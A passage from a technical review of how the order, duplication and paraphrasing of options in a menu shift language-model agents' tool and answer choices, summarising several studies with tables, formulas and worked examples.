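where C_t is the set of tasks the agent gets right with menu t. If the agent gets 60 tasks right with the first menu and 45 of those right with all eight, R_8 is 45/60, or 0.75. A task that the agent gets wrong once no longer counts as retained, even if a later menu restores the right answer.

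Average accuracy can miss nearly all of this. The table shows invented results for 100 tasks before and after a reordering.

| Original menu | Reordered menu | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 13 |
| Wrong | The same wrong tool | 9 |
| Wrong | A different wrong tool | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, but the agent makes a different choice on 33 of the 100 tasks. It retains only 58 of its 70 correct answers, or 83%, and gains 13 new ones that offset the 12 it loses. Song and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in one version of Jev when they reversed the order of the options in 1,700 exam questions. That version lost 113 correct answers, gained 120 and switched from one wrong answer to another on 176 questions.

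A position effect can also shrink while individual choices remain unstable. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measure the position effect as the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. They use every rotation of each question's answer options, so that differences between questions don't look like a position effect. Such differences could arise because 41 of their questions had an answer such as "all of the above", which was in position D for 37 of them. With one small model, written reasoning cut the standard deviation from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but the proportion of questions on which the answer changed stayed at just over half.

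Typed decision models return probabilities, which allow a finer measure. Rajput and colleagues track L, the log-odds between two options that appear on both menus, and use a *squared-excess* statistic to remove the noise:

y = (ΔL)² − (n_a² + n_b²) / 2

ΔL is the difference between a run with the original menu and a run with the changed one. n_a is the difference between two runs with the original menu, and n_b is the difference between two runs with the changed menu. Both n_a and n_b contain the noise of two runs, so half the square of each estimates the noise variance of one run with that menu. ΔL contains the noise of one run from each menu, so subtracting both estimates from ΔL² removes what that noise adds on average.

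For example, suppose the log-odds of deleting over asking are 0.50 and 0.40 in two runs with the original menu, and 0.10 and 0.30 in two runs with the new one. Comparing the first run from each menu gives ΔL = 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, and its square is 0.16. Runs with the same menu differ by 0.10 for the original and 0.20 for the new one, so y = 0.16 − (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.135. Because y is unreliable for a single task and may be negative, the developer should average it over many tasks before taking the square root. If the average were 0.135, the typical shift would be 0.37.

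Squaring keeps shifts in opposite directions from cancelling, but it also removes the direction of each shift, so Rajput and colleagues also report the average of ΔL. They first add 0.005 to every probability because Jev rounds to the nearest 0.01 and often returns zero, whose logarithm is undefined. An agent that reasons before it acts doesn't give a single probability, but the same subtraction works with the share of trials in which the agent selects each option, measured over repeated batches.

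### Separating position from content

Suppose the calendar agent can delete events with either of two equivalent tools, one of which has a clearer description. If the clearer one is always first, the test can't show whether the description or the position attracted the agent. A *conditional logit* model separates the two by giving each a term:

P(i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 for the clearer description and 0 for the other, so β measures the effect of the description. The term γ_i measures the effect of position i compared with the last position, whose γ is 0.

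If β is 1 and γ for first place is 1.5, the agent chooses the clearer tool 92% of the time when it is first and 38% when it is second. The developer can also calculate β and γ from these shares by converting them to log-odds, which are 2.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is β, and half their difference is γ. With more tools, statistical software finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) fits such a model to shopping agents that chose from eight products placed at random in a grid. The model has separate terms for rows and columns, and a constant for each product so that the product's own appeal isn't mistaken for a position effect.

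Conditional logit has the same form as Luce's formula, so it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It suits comparisons between menus that have the same number of tools and differ in one field, but it could mislead a developer who used it to predict the effect of adding a clone of an existing tool.

The model also fails when choices are completely one-sided. If the agent always takes the first tool, a larger γ always fits slightly better, so no finite estimate exists. We also can't measure the description's effect, because position determined every choice. Li and colleagues found several such cases and warn against treating the metadata estimates from these cases as real effects.

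One way to measure how strongly a menu steers an agent is to make the favoured option worse until the agent starts to switch. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) raised the price of a product with a promotional claim until shopping agents chose it only half the time. Six claims or framings each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to reach that halfway point ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A developer could run a similar test on tools by adding a stated fee or delay to the favoured one.

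### Uniform choice and invariant choice

Blankenstein and colleagues measure bias as the distance from uniform choice. They compute the total variation distance twice, once for how often the agent selects each tool across all orders and once for how often it selects each list position, and average the two. The calculation below applies their score to three simple agents, each choosing among five equivalent tools in all five rotations of the list.

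| Agent | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined score | Tasks with changed choices, five rotations | Tasks with changed choices, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same tool | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the first tool | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The first two agents have the same combined score, although reordering never affects one and always affects the other. One picks the same tool every time, which satisfies choice invariance but sends all the business to one provider. The other always picks the first tool listed, so every provider gets an equal share over the five rotations and the tool shares alone look fair. Buecheler and colleagues warn about this in tests with two products, where an agent that always takes the first one listed appears indifferent because each product is chosen in half the trials.

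The random agent's selection shares are fair and invariant, but its individual choices are almost never stable. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. Random choice spreads requests among competing weather services, but it makes faults harder to reproduce and is harmless only if the tools are equivalent.

Uniform choice can depend on the menu. If one of five providers lists its tool twice, choosing uniformly among the six entries gives that provider a third of the requests instead of a fifth. To treat providers equally, the agent has to recognise the duplicate and choose uniformly among providers. A developer should decide in advance whether the aim is to treat providers fairly or to keep the agent's choices independent of presentation. The reference distribution for testing fairness is whatever the developer considers fair, which needn't be uniform, while the reference for testing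 independence from presentation is the agent's own behaviour with the original menu.

### Fixing the test in advance

Running another variation of a menu costs very little, so it is easy to keep changing the test until it gives the expected answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a simulation of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Some combinations showed a strong effect, some showed none, and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction.

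*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, settings and prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. Researchers also list every variant they will run and disclose any pilot tests. Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration achieves little when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, arguing that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only some, which makes preregistration more useful. For a menu test, the plan should also include the menus and the table that maps each entry to a real option.

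Li and colleagues excluded trials in which the model called none of the tools. This was reasonable because they were comparing tools, and the rule removed at most 1.3% of trials in any configuration. In a safety test, the same rule could remove the most important result. Suppose the calendar agent deletes in 40 trials, updates in 20 and replies without a tool in 40, and a new menu changes these numbers to 60, 30 and 10. Deletions make up two thirds of the tool calls under both menus, so a test that excludes the trials without a tool call finds no change.

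The developer should specify in the plan how large a difference would matter, since failing to detect one doesn't establish invariance. With a margin of five percentage points, an estimated change of one point supports invariance if its confidence interval runs from −2 to 3, but not if it runs from −6 to 8. The developer should calculate the interval by comparing the menus within each task and resampling whole tasks, because repeated trials and paraphrases of one request are not independent, and ten requests with 100 trials each still cover only ten situations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for the sample size needed to detect a given difference. If the test includes many menus, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends specifying in advance how the analysis will control the extra risk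 of false positives.

A developer who uses the results to improve a prompt should keep some menu rewrites out of that process. If the agent has stopped reacting to five familiar orders and two alternative names, only new orders, names and splits can show whether it has become less sensitive to menus in general. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) extends the idea to models by having researchers commit to running the same test on a future release, because settings tuned to produce a result with one model often fail to produce it with another. The commitment has to define the qualifying releases precisely enough for an outsider to identify them.

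## The order of options

The order of the options in a menu can decide which tool an agent calls. In one test with two identical listings, two OpenAI models chose the tool listed first in about 86% of trials. The effect is much smaller, and sometimes absent, when one option is clearly right.

### How position enters the computation

A tool's position in the menu affects how a language model processes it. One reason is *causal attention*. Attention is the step in which the network combines information from different tokens, and in most language models each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the calendar menu, the network builds its representation of `search_events`, which comes first, without information about the other three tools, while its representation of `ask_user`, which comes last, can draw on all of them. The model names a tool only after processing the whole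 menu, so it can use every entry, but it had more context when it built its representations of the later ones.

*Position encoding* is another reason order matters. It gives the network information about where tokens are, usually by making the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. The last tool on the list is closer than the first to the point where the model chooses, so the same description may affect the choice more or less depending on its place in the list.

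Labels can also affect the choice, separately from order. If a menu marks its options A to D, a model may pick "A" more often, whatever it stands for. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study that identified such preferences as a major source of bias in multiple-choice tests. Agents usually call tools by name, so label preferences matter mainly for numbered lists, such as a list of plans.

Examples in the prompt can also create a preference for certain positions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question in each of four positions and measured the accuracy at each. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15 percentage points without examples and 57 with five worked examples. They suggest this may be because the correct answers in such examples are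 unevenly spread over the labels.

Causal attention and position encoding are built into the networks, so the order of options can affect a choice. But we can't predict from them how large the effect will be or which position will gain. A model that scores each option separately avoids order effects from both sources, because no option's score depends on where the others are. Song and colleagues describe an open decision model, CLM, that works this way.

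In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested two possible explanations for why small open models chose early options too often from long lists. The first was that the models preferred low numbers. When the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first option had the highest number, the models still favoured early options, which suggests that they were responding to order. The second was that the models gave early options more attention. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to later options, yet both chose early ones disproportionately. The amount of attention an option receives is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will choose it, although causal attention could still cause the bias because it shapes every representation in the network. Lin and colleagues describe patterns of behaviour and don't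 claim a complete causal account.

### Interchangeable tools

BiasBusters compares how a tool's position in the list affects tool choice across seven models. Blankenstein and colleagues ran the experiment three times, using ten groups of five equivalent tools, 100 requests per group and five rotations of each list. Each model therefore made 5,000 choices per run, and wrote a short passage of reasoning before each call. The position score is 0 when choices are spread evenly over the five positions and 0.8 when every choice goes to one position.

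| Model | Position bias | Tool bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |

DeepSeek's score means about half of its choices would have to move to another position for every position to be chosen equally often. If a single position received all the excess, it would be chosen about 70% of the time instead of 20%. For Qwen3 235B, the same calculation gives 37%. Where position mattered, the models tended to favour tools near the top of the list.

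Within individual groups of tools, the more strongly a model preferred one tool, the less position usually affected its choice. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates. Part of this pattern comes from how the position score is calculated, because a model that always chose the same tool would score 0.

Better evidence comes from *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), which varied how much the tools differed. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. Wang ran every pair in both orders. With identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each chose a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it was listed first. With listings that were equivalent but not identical, the gap was 47 points for nano and 78 for mini. The gap disappeared when a coverage limit ruled out one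 of the tools. For example, when the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi and one weather tool covered only the United States, both models chose the other tool in either position.

A constant effect of position on log-odds would produce this pattern. Suppose being listed first adds 1.8 to a tool's log-odds of being chosen over its rival. If the two tools are otherwise equally attractive, each is chosen 86% of the time when listed first and 14% when listed second, a gap of 72 points. If one tool is better by 3 in log-odds, it is chosen 99% of the time when first and 77% when second, a gap of 22 points. If it is better by 6, the gap is only about 1 point, even though being first still adds 1.8.

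When a user tells the calendar agent "Clear my Friday afternoon", the agent may be almost equally likely to delete the events or to ask first. The order of the options can matter most in close decisions like this one.

The size of the gap varied with the subject matter. Wang held back three application areas until the analysis was final. In those areas, identical listings produced a gap of 65 points for nano and 35 for mini. With equivalent listings, nano's gap was 5 points (confidence interval −12 to 22).

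Some models prefer a later position. In earlier, exploratory trials with two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and the two GPT-5.4 models chose the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21%. The preferred position can also change within one model. Wang gave nano a choice between two tools, one of which had a numeric limit too small for the job, such as an email tool limited to 3 recipients when the newsletter had 120 subscribers, and praised that tool in its description. Across four such applications, nano chose the capable tool in roughly 13% of trials when it was listed first and 85% when it was listed second. The difference fell from about 71 points to 20 when Wang removed the praise and showed each limit in a separate field.

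It isn't clear why nano's preference reversed, but the reversal means a developer can't safely measure a model's position effect on one menu and subtract it from the results on another. The reversal also mattered in practice, because in these trials the order often determined whether the agent called a tool that could do the job.

All of these tests isolate a single call. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured success on whole computer tasks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could click, type or call a tool at each of up to 15 steps. The menu normally lists the tools alphabetically. With the order shuffled, the success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. The gain came from the 111 tasks that no available tool made more efficient, where success rose from 9.9% to 18.0%. On the other 250 tasks, it barely changed, going from 24.9% to 24.7%.

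Jia and colleagues suggest that an agent may get hints about other ways to do a task from the order of the descriptions, even when no tool suits the task. This is possible, but the result could easily be chance. The gain on those 111 tasks was only about nine extra successes, and the agent sampled its actions at a temperature of 1. The researchers also tested shuffling on just one model and gave no margin of error.

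### The same questions in eight orders

Typed decision models usually don't write out reasoning that might correct for the order of the options. Song and colleagues compared 20 systems: two versions of Jev, twelve open models that reproduce its behaviour, and six generative language models set to low reasoning effort. The main test had 1,700 exam questions with 4 to 32 options each. Of these, 1,200 came from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level knowledge, and 500 from LEXam, a collection of law exams. Each system answered every question eight times, with the options in a different order each time.

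Across the eight orders, no system's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 percentage points. Individual answers were much less stable, as the results of reversing the order show for three of the systems.

| System | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Share of questions with a changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol (generative) | 56 | 62 | 52 | 10% |
| Jev 1.14 | 113 | 120 | 176 | 24% |
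| AutoTrust-JEV-9B (reproduction) | 167 | 170 | 377 | 42% |

The reproduction changed its choice on 714 questions and got three more answers right than before. Two of the generative models were also unstable. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed 459 choices and GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620.

Some of these choices would have changed even if the options had stayed in the same order, so the next table compares requests in eight different orders with eight requests in the original order. For each set, it shows the proportion of initially correct answers that a system got wrong at least once in the seven later requests.

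| System | Same order every time | Eight different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Jev | 9% | 27–28% |
| Twelve reproductions | 0–1% | 23–64% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 48% |

GLM-5.3-Flash lost the most correct answers of the six generative models, but most of that loss had little to do with order. The reproductions, by contrast, almost always repeated their answers when the menu stayed the same, but lost a large share of their correct answers when the order changed. A developer who got the same answer from one of them twice with the same menu would learn very little about its sensitivity to order.

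Jev changed its answer more often when the options were reordered than when the question was simply repeated. The share of questions with a changed answer was 26 percentage points higher with reordering, compared with 2 to 7 points higher for the generative models and 36 to 69 for the reproductions.

Models with more knowledge may face fewer close decisions, so Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 487 questions that both versions of Jev and all six generative models initially got right. Jev kept 84% to 85% of these answers through all eight orders. GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 98%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 96%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 93%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept 85% and GLM-5.3-Flash kept only 70%. The typed format therefore doesn't protect a correct choice from reordering. But the comparison can't show that the format causes the problem, because the systems also differ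 in training, size and use of reasoning.

In this experiment, each option kept its identifier when the order changed, so a fixed preference for one identifier can't by itself explain why reordering changed the choices. An unusual sequence of identifiers might still have had some effect, and Song and colleagues didn't test identifiers separately.

Jev changed its answer on about 21% of the law questions with four options and on 68% to 74% of those with 32. The two groups contained different questions, so the number of options may not be the cause, and the rate did not rise steadily between four and ten options across the full collection. Changed answers were more clearly associated with difficulty. Among SuperGPQA questions with ten options, Jev changed its answer on 28% to 30% of the easy ones and 65% to 67% of the hard ones. This fits the results for tools, since a hard question is more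 likely to leave several options almost equally plausible.

Order also affected answers on short menus. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions with four options each, the two versions of Jev lost 16% and 22% of their initially correct answers over eight different orders, compared with 4% and 7% over eight repeats of the same order.

Voting over all eight orders, by taking the most common answer, raised Jev's accuracy by only about one percentage point over its average for a single order. The gains for the generative models ranged from 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol to 5.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Song and colleagues found no clear difference in Jev's final accuracy between voting over eight orders and voting over eight repeats of the original order.

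Voting across orders can make a choice depend less on the menu's layout, but the choice will be right only if the right option wins enough of the votes. On more than half of the law questions where Jev's answer changed with the order, it did not choose the right option in any order. Unanimous answers were often wrong as well. Jev chose the same option in all eight orders on 58% to 59% of the main questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong, compared with about a fifth of the generative models' unanimous answers.

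### The pull of early options in long lists

A tool registry may return dozens of candidates, far more than most tests include. Lin and colleagues gave small open language models between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of which was correct, in tasks such as finding a relevant document or matching a hospital record to a diagnosis. Choosing a tool from many similar descriptions is much the same problem, although none of these tasks involved calling tools.

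The models chose more often from the front of the list as it grew longer, although the correct answers were spread evenly. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, compared with 69% for Phi-4-mini and 46% for the larger Qwen3-30B. If the choices had been spread evenly, the share would have been 20%.

To separate the effect of position from that of content, the researchers first recorded which wrong option scored highest when the correct one was absent. They then inserted the correct option at different points in the list, keeping the wrong options fixed. In lists of 80 options, the later the correct option appeared, the lower its probability and the more often Llama-3.1-8B still chose that wrong option. Some stronger models partly recovered when the correct option was very close to the end.

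Accuracy also fell as the lists grew. On 1,000 document-finding questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered accuracy from 95% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 88% to 29% for Phi-4-mini, and from 99% to 91% for Qwen3-30B. Prompt length explains only part of the drop. Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed Llama's accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points on the document task but lowered it by up to 8.5 points on the diagnoses.

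GPT-5.4, a stronger model, held up better, but its accuracy on the diagnoses still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Accuracy can fall for reasons other than position, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 shared the smaller models' preference for early options.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

Larger models are usually less sensitive to order, but sensitivity doesn't fall steadily with size. In BiasBusters, larger Qwen3 models had lower combined scores for tool and position bias, with a noticeable drop at 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured position bias alone and found a less regular pattern. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the gap between the best and worst positions was 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.8 for Qwen3-32B and 6.6 for Qwen3-235B. The gap was 4.6 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

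*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions, and found that some of the larger models had the strongest preferences for particular positions. Writing a question is different from choosing an option, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

Written reasoning helps more clearly when a question has a right answer. In Li and colleagues' test, asking models to think step by step cut the gap from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller gap in its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer, than in its standard mode. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias.

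That conclusion is too strong for agents. Some of the gains did not carry over to other languages. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning but no thinking mode. The measure also averages over questions, so it can miss changes to individual answers, as it would have with Hanna and Feng's small model. On Lin and colleagues' long lists, reasoning raised accuracy but left most of the preference for early options in place.

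When choosing between interchangeable tools, the models in BiasBusters reasoned briefly before each call and still had position scores of up to 0.504. Longer reasoning could help an agent notice that a task exceeds one tool's limit, but if two tools are equivalent, reasoning can't find a better one and something else has to break the tie. An agent could choose at random. Taking the first suitable tool is not a mistake about the task, but it harms the providers listed lower down.

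The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered exam questions at low reasoning effort, and both kept at least 96% of the answers that every model initially got right. The tool-calling results come from older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the large gaps there appeared when the tools were equivalent. An exam question has one correct answer, so good exam results are weak evidence of how the newest models choose between equivalent tools.

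Even a small position effect could matter if one agent's choice changes the order of the list for the next. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups of agents choosing songs, in some conditions from a list sorted by earlier agents' recommendations. The agents appeared less drawn to the top of the list than people were, though the evidence for this is tentative. According to the paper, a slight preference could still lead a whole group towards whichever option was at the top early on. A tool registry that sorted tools by past use would create the same feedback.

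## Splitting and duplicating options

Suppose an agent chooses among three tools with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a developer then lists the second tool three times. If each copy keeps the original's score, the weights add up to 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives the first tool a probability of 0.375, each copy 0.1875 and the last tool 0.0625. The copies' probabilities add up to 0.5625, so an agent that samples its actions now uses the second tool more than half the time, even though the menu offers no new tools.

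A greedy agent still picks the first tool, which remains twice as probable as any single copy. Adding more copies doesn't change that ratio, because it raises the denominator without changing any tool's score. The greedy choice could change if the program added up the copies' probabilities before comparing options, if a paraphrase scored higher than the original wording, or if the extra entries altered the scores of the others.

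Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, give the general formula for this dilution. If a menu has a right option R and m extra copies of a wrong option W, then

P(R) = exp(z_R) / (Σ_j exp(z_j) + (m + 1) exp(z_W))

where the sum covers every option except W and its copies. As m grows, P(R) falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/m. The copies together overtake the right option once m exceeds exp(z_R − z_W) − 1. In the example above the first tool is twice as probable as the second, so the threshold is 1, and the second extra copy crosses it. Changing the temperature doesn't help a greedy agent, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order alone.

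### Five paraphrases of a wrong answer

Ahmmed and Tuhin tested the typed decision model Laya-421M on 100 requests, mostly the kind a support desk receives. Each request had one right option and three wrong ones, and the researchers added up to five paraphrases of one wrong option.

| Paraphrases added | Accuracy | Choices that changed | Total probability of the wrong option and its paraphrases |
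|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 88% | 4% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 56% | 40% | 0.49 |

One or two paraphrases did almost no harm to accuracy. The damage began with the third.

Accuracy here depends only on the most probable option, so dilution can't explain the fall. In one test case, a customer asked about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. With four options, Laya gave "card terms" a probability of 0.91 and "find an ATM" 0.03. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the ATM option, card terms fell to 0.17 and the original ATM option rose to 0.58. Adding five exact copies with unchanged scores would have left card terms at 0.79. Instead, the odds between card terms and the original ATM option went from 31 to 1 in favour of card terms to more than 3 to 1 against.

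Ahmmed and Tuhin therefore distinguish two levels of failure. *Crowding* happens in the softmax, when extra options take a share of the total probability. *Entanglement* happens earlier, when the options change one another's scores (logits) through attention. Laya reads all the options together, so each option's score can depend on the text of the others. On 32 questions that Laya had originally answered correctly, a clone's logit exceeded the right option's before the softmax, by 1.19 on average. Those 32 questions account for the entire 32-point fall in accuracy over 100 questions, so crowding contributed nothing to it.

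Attention may not explain all of the effect either. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option creates five more chances that one of its wordings will score well, which could happen even in a model that scored each option separately. Testing five exact copies, or five unrelated wrong options, would help separate these causes, but the experiment included neither.

### A discount for similar options

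The arithmetic of crowding suggests a correction. If n identical entries should count as one, each should have 1/n of its weight. Dividing the weight exp(z/T) by n is the same as subtracting log n from z/T. The program doesn't know n in advance, so Ahmmed and Tuhin estimate it from how similar the options' internal representations are:

c_i = Σ_j S_ij^γ

adjusted logit = z_i/T − log c_i

S_ij is the cosine similarity of options i and j, which is 1 when their representations point in the same direction. Similarities below a chosen threshold count as 0, and the exponent γ ≥ 1 reduces the effect of partial similarity. Each option has a similarity of 1 with itself, so an option that resembles no other on the menu has c = 1 and keeps its score.

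In the opening example, the three copies each have c = 3. Their weights fall from 0.3 to 0.1, the total returns to 1, and the tools get back their original shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The temperature has to be applied before the subtraction. At a temperature of 0.5, subtracting first would divide each copy's weight by 9 instead of 3, and the copied tool would lose most of its share.

Paraphrases are harder to count. In Laya, paraphrases of the same option had an average similarity of 0.93 after adjustment. With γ = 2, c is about 5.3 instead of 6 for an original and five paraphrases, so the group keeps roughly an eighth more weight than a single option should.

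Ahmmed and Tuhin subtract an average representation, computed over a fixed set of training examples, before comparing options. This is needed because language models' representations all point in broadly similar directions. Without the subtraction, even distinct options had a similarity of 0.80, and the discount, with a threshold of 0.5, would have treated them all as clones. The subtraction lowers their similarity to 0.46. Subtracting the average of the options on the menu doesn't work, because when six of nine entries belong to one group, the average lies close to that group and its members no longer look alike.

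The discount had mixed results. The table gives accuracy without clones and with five paraphrases of a wrong option, on 100 questions per row.

| Model | Task | Plain softmax | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Support requests | 96% → 57% | 96% → 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Banking requests | 75% → 43% | 72% → 51% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Mixed decisions | 27% → 17% | 27% → 16% |
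| Laya-421M | Support requests | 88% → 56% | 88% → 56% |
| Laya-421M | Banking requests | 93% → 69% | 93% → 69% |
| Jeva-4B | Banking requests | 30% → 11% | 30% → 12% |

The discount failed on Laya partly because its formula limits how far it can lower a clone's logit. With five clones, the limit is log 6, or 1.79, so the discount can't restore the right option if a clone leads by more than that. But only 6 of the 32 overturned answers had a gap that large, and the discount restored none of the other 26. Attention had also made the right option's representation resemble those of the clones, so on average the discount penalised the right option more than the clones.

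Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute the better results on Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD to the model scoring each option independently, which would leave crowding as the only problem. This explanation is doubtful because crowding alone can't change the top choice, and the prompt in the paper's appendix lists all the options together and asks for a letter. The gains on the first two tasks are still evidence that a similarity discount can restore some right answers, though the researchers used different settings for different tasks.

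For Laya, they also tried to stop entanglement at its source. They blocked attention between options and trained small additional layers to make up for the lost comparison. With five paraphrases, accuracy rose from 56% to 74%, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. But accuracy on the original menus fell from 88% to 78%, and the modified model remained worse than the original until there were three paraphrases. (The block isn't complete, because each option can still draw on the shared text, which can draw on every option.)

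The researchers then added a gate that uses the modified model only when two options contain similar words. This kept the original 88% on clean menus and the 74% with five paraphrases. But on banking requests, the gated system reached only 72% with five paraphrases, 3 points above plain softmax. The gate could also miss two descriptions of the same tool that share no words.

### One more option in Jev

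In a preregistered study of 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13.0, Rajput and colleagues found that adding even one irrelevant option changes the odds between the others. For each of 2,500 short texts, they first offered Jev the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They measured how the log-odds between the original two shifted on the 647 texts where each of those two had a probability of at least 0.05.

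The next table covers the two main datasets, banking queries and requests to a general assistant. The typical shift is a root mean square in nats (natural-logarithm units), with run-to-run noise removed. The average shift is signed, and a positive value favours the correct label.

| Added option | Typical shift | Average shift | Top choice changed (all banking queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
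| Random label from the same subject | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

When the researchers repeated the original menu, the top choice changed on 1% of queries. The 14.7% figure for paraphrases may include switches from the wrong label to its own paraphrase, which wouldn't be real changes of choice.

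A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.63 or up to 0.76. This rarely changes which option is most probable, but it can change what a program does if the program acts only when a probability passes a fixed threshold. If the calendar program deletes events without asking whenever the probability of deletion reaches 0.75, one extra tool on the menu could determine whether it asks the user first.

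Labels from an unrelated subject received at most 0.1% of the probability but still changed the odds between the other two. Crowding can't explain this, because it leaves the ratio between existing options unchanged. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the options together, so each option's score depends on the others. The effect was no smaller when they gave the labels neutral names and moved the original wording into the descriptions.

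The paraphrase also helps test two theories of choice. Under Luce's rule, a duplicate takes a full share of its own from all the other options, while under elimination by aspects it splits the

original's share. On average, Jev gave the right label a share of 0.656 before the paraphrase was added and 0.640 afterwards, whereas Luce's rule predicts about 0.49. The right label thus kept almost all of its share, but Jev divided the rest unevenly, giving 0.236 to the original wrong label and 0.124 to the paraphrase.

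| Theory or system | Change in log-odds, right label over the original wrong label | Change in log-odds, right label over both wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Kev-4B, which scores each option separately | +0.01 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which reads the list in its prompt | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Jev's behavior is about halfway between Luce's rule and elimination by aspects on one measure, and 84% of the way to elimination by aspects on the other. Kev-4B behaves almost as Luce's rule predicts, which is expected of a model that scores options separately.

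Jev's mild response to a paraphrase doesn't contradict the large drop in Laya's accuracy, because one paraphrase barely affected Laya too, and Rajput and colleagues never added more than one. They also used short label names, whereas Laya's options included descriptions. Whether five paraphrases would affect Jev more is unknown.

### Longer lists and separate questions

The distortion in Jev grew steadily as the menu got longer. Rajput and colleagues kept the same two labels first and second and filled the rest with either labels from the same subject or unrelated ones.

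| Options on the menu | Typical shift, same subject | Typical shift, unrelated | Accuracy, same subject | Accuracy, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| 255 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 83.9% | 81.4% |

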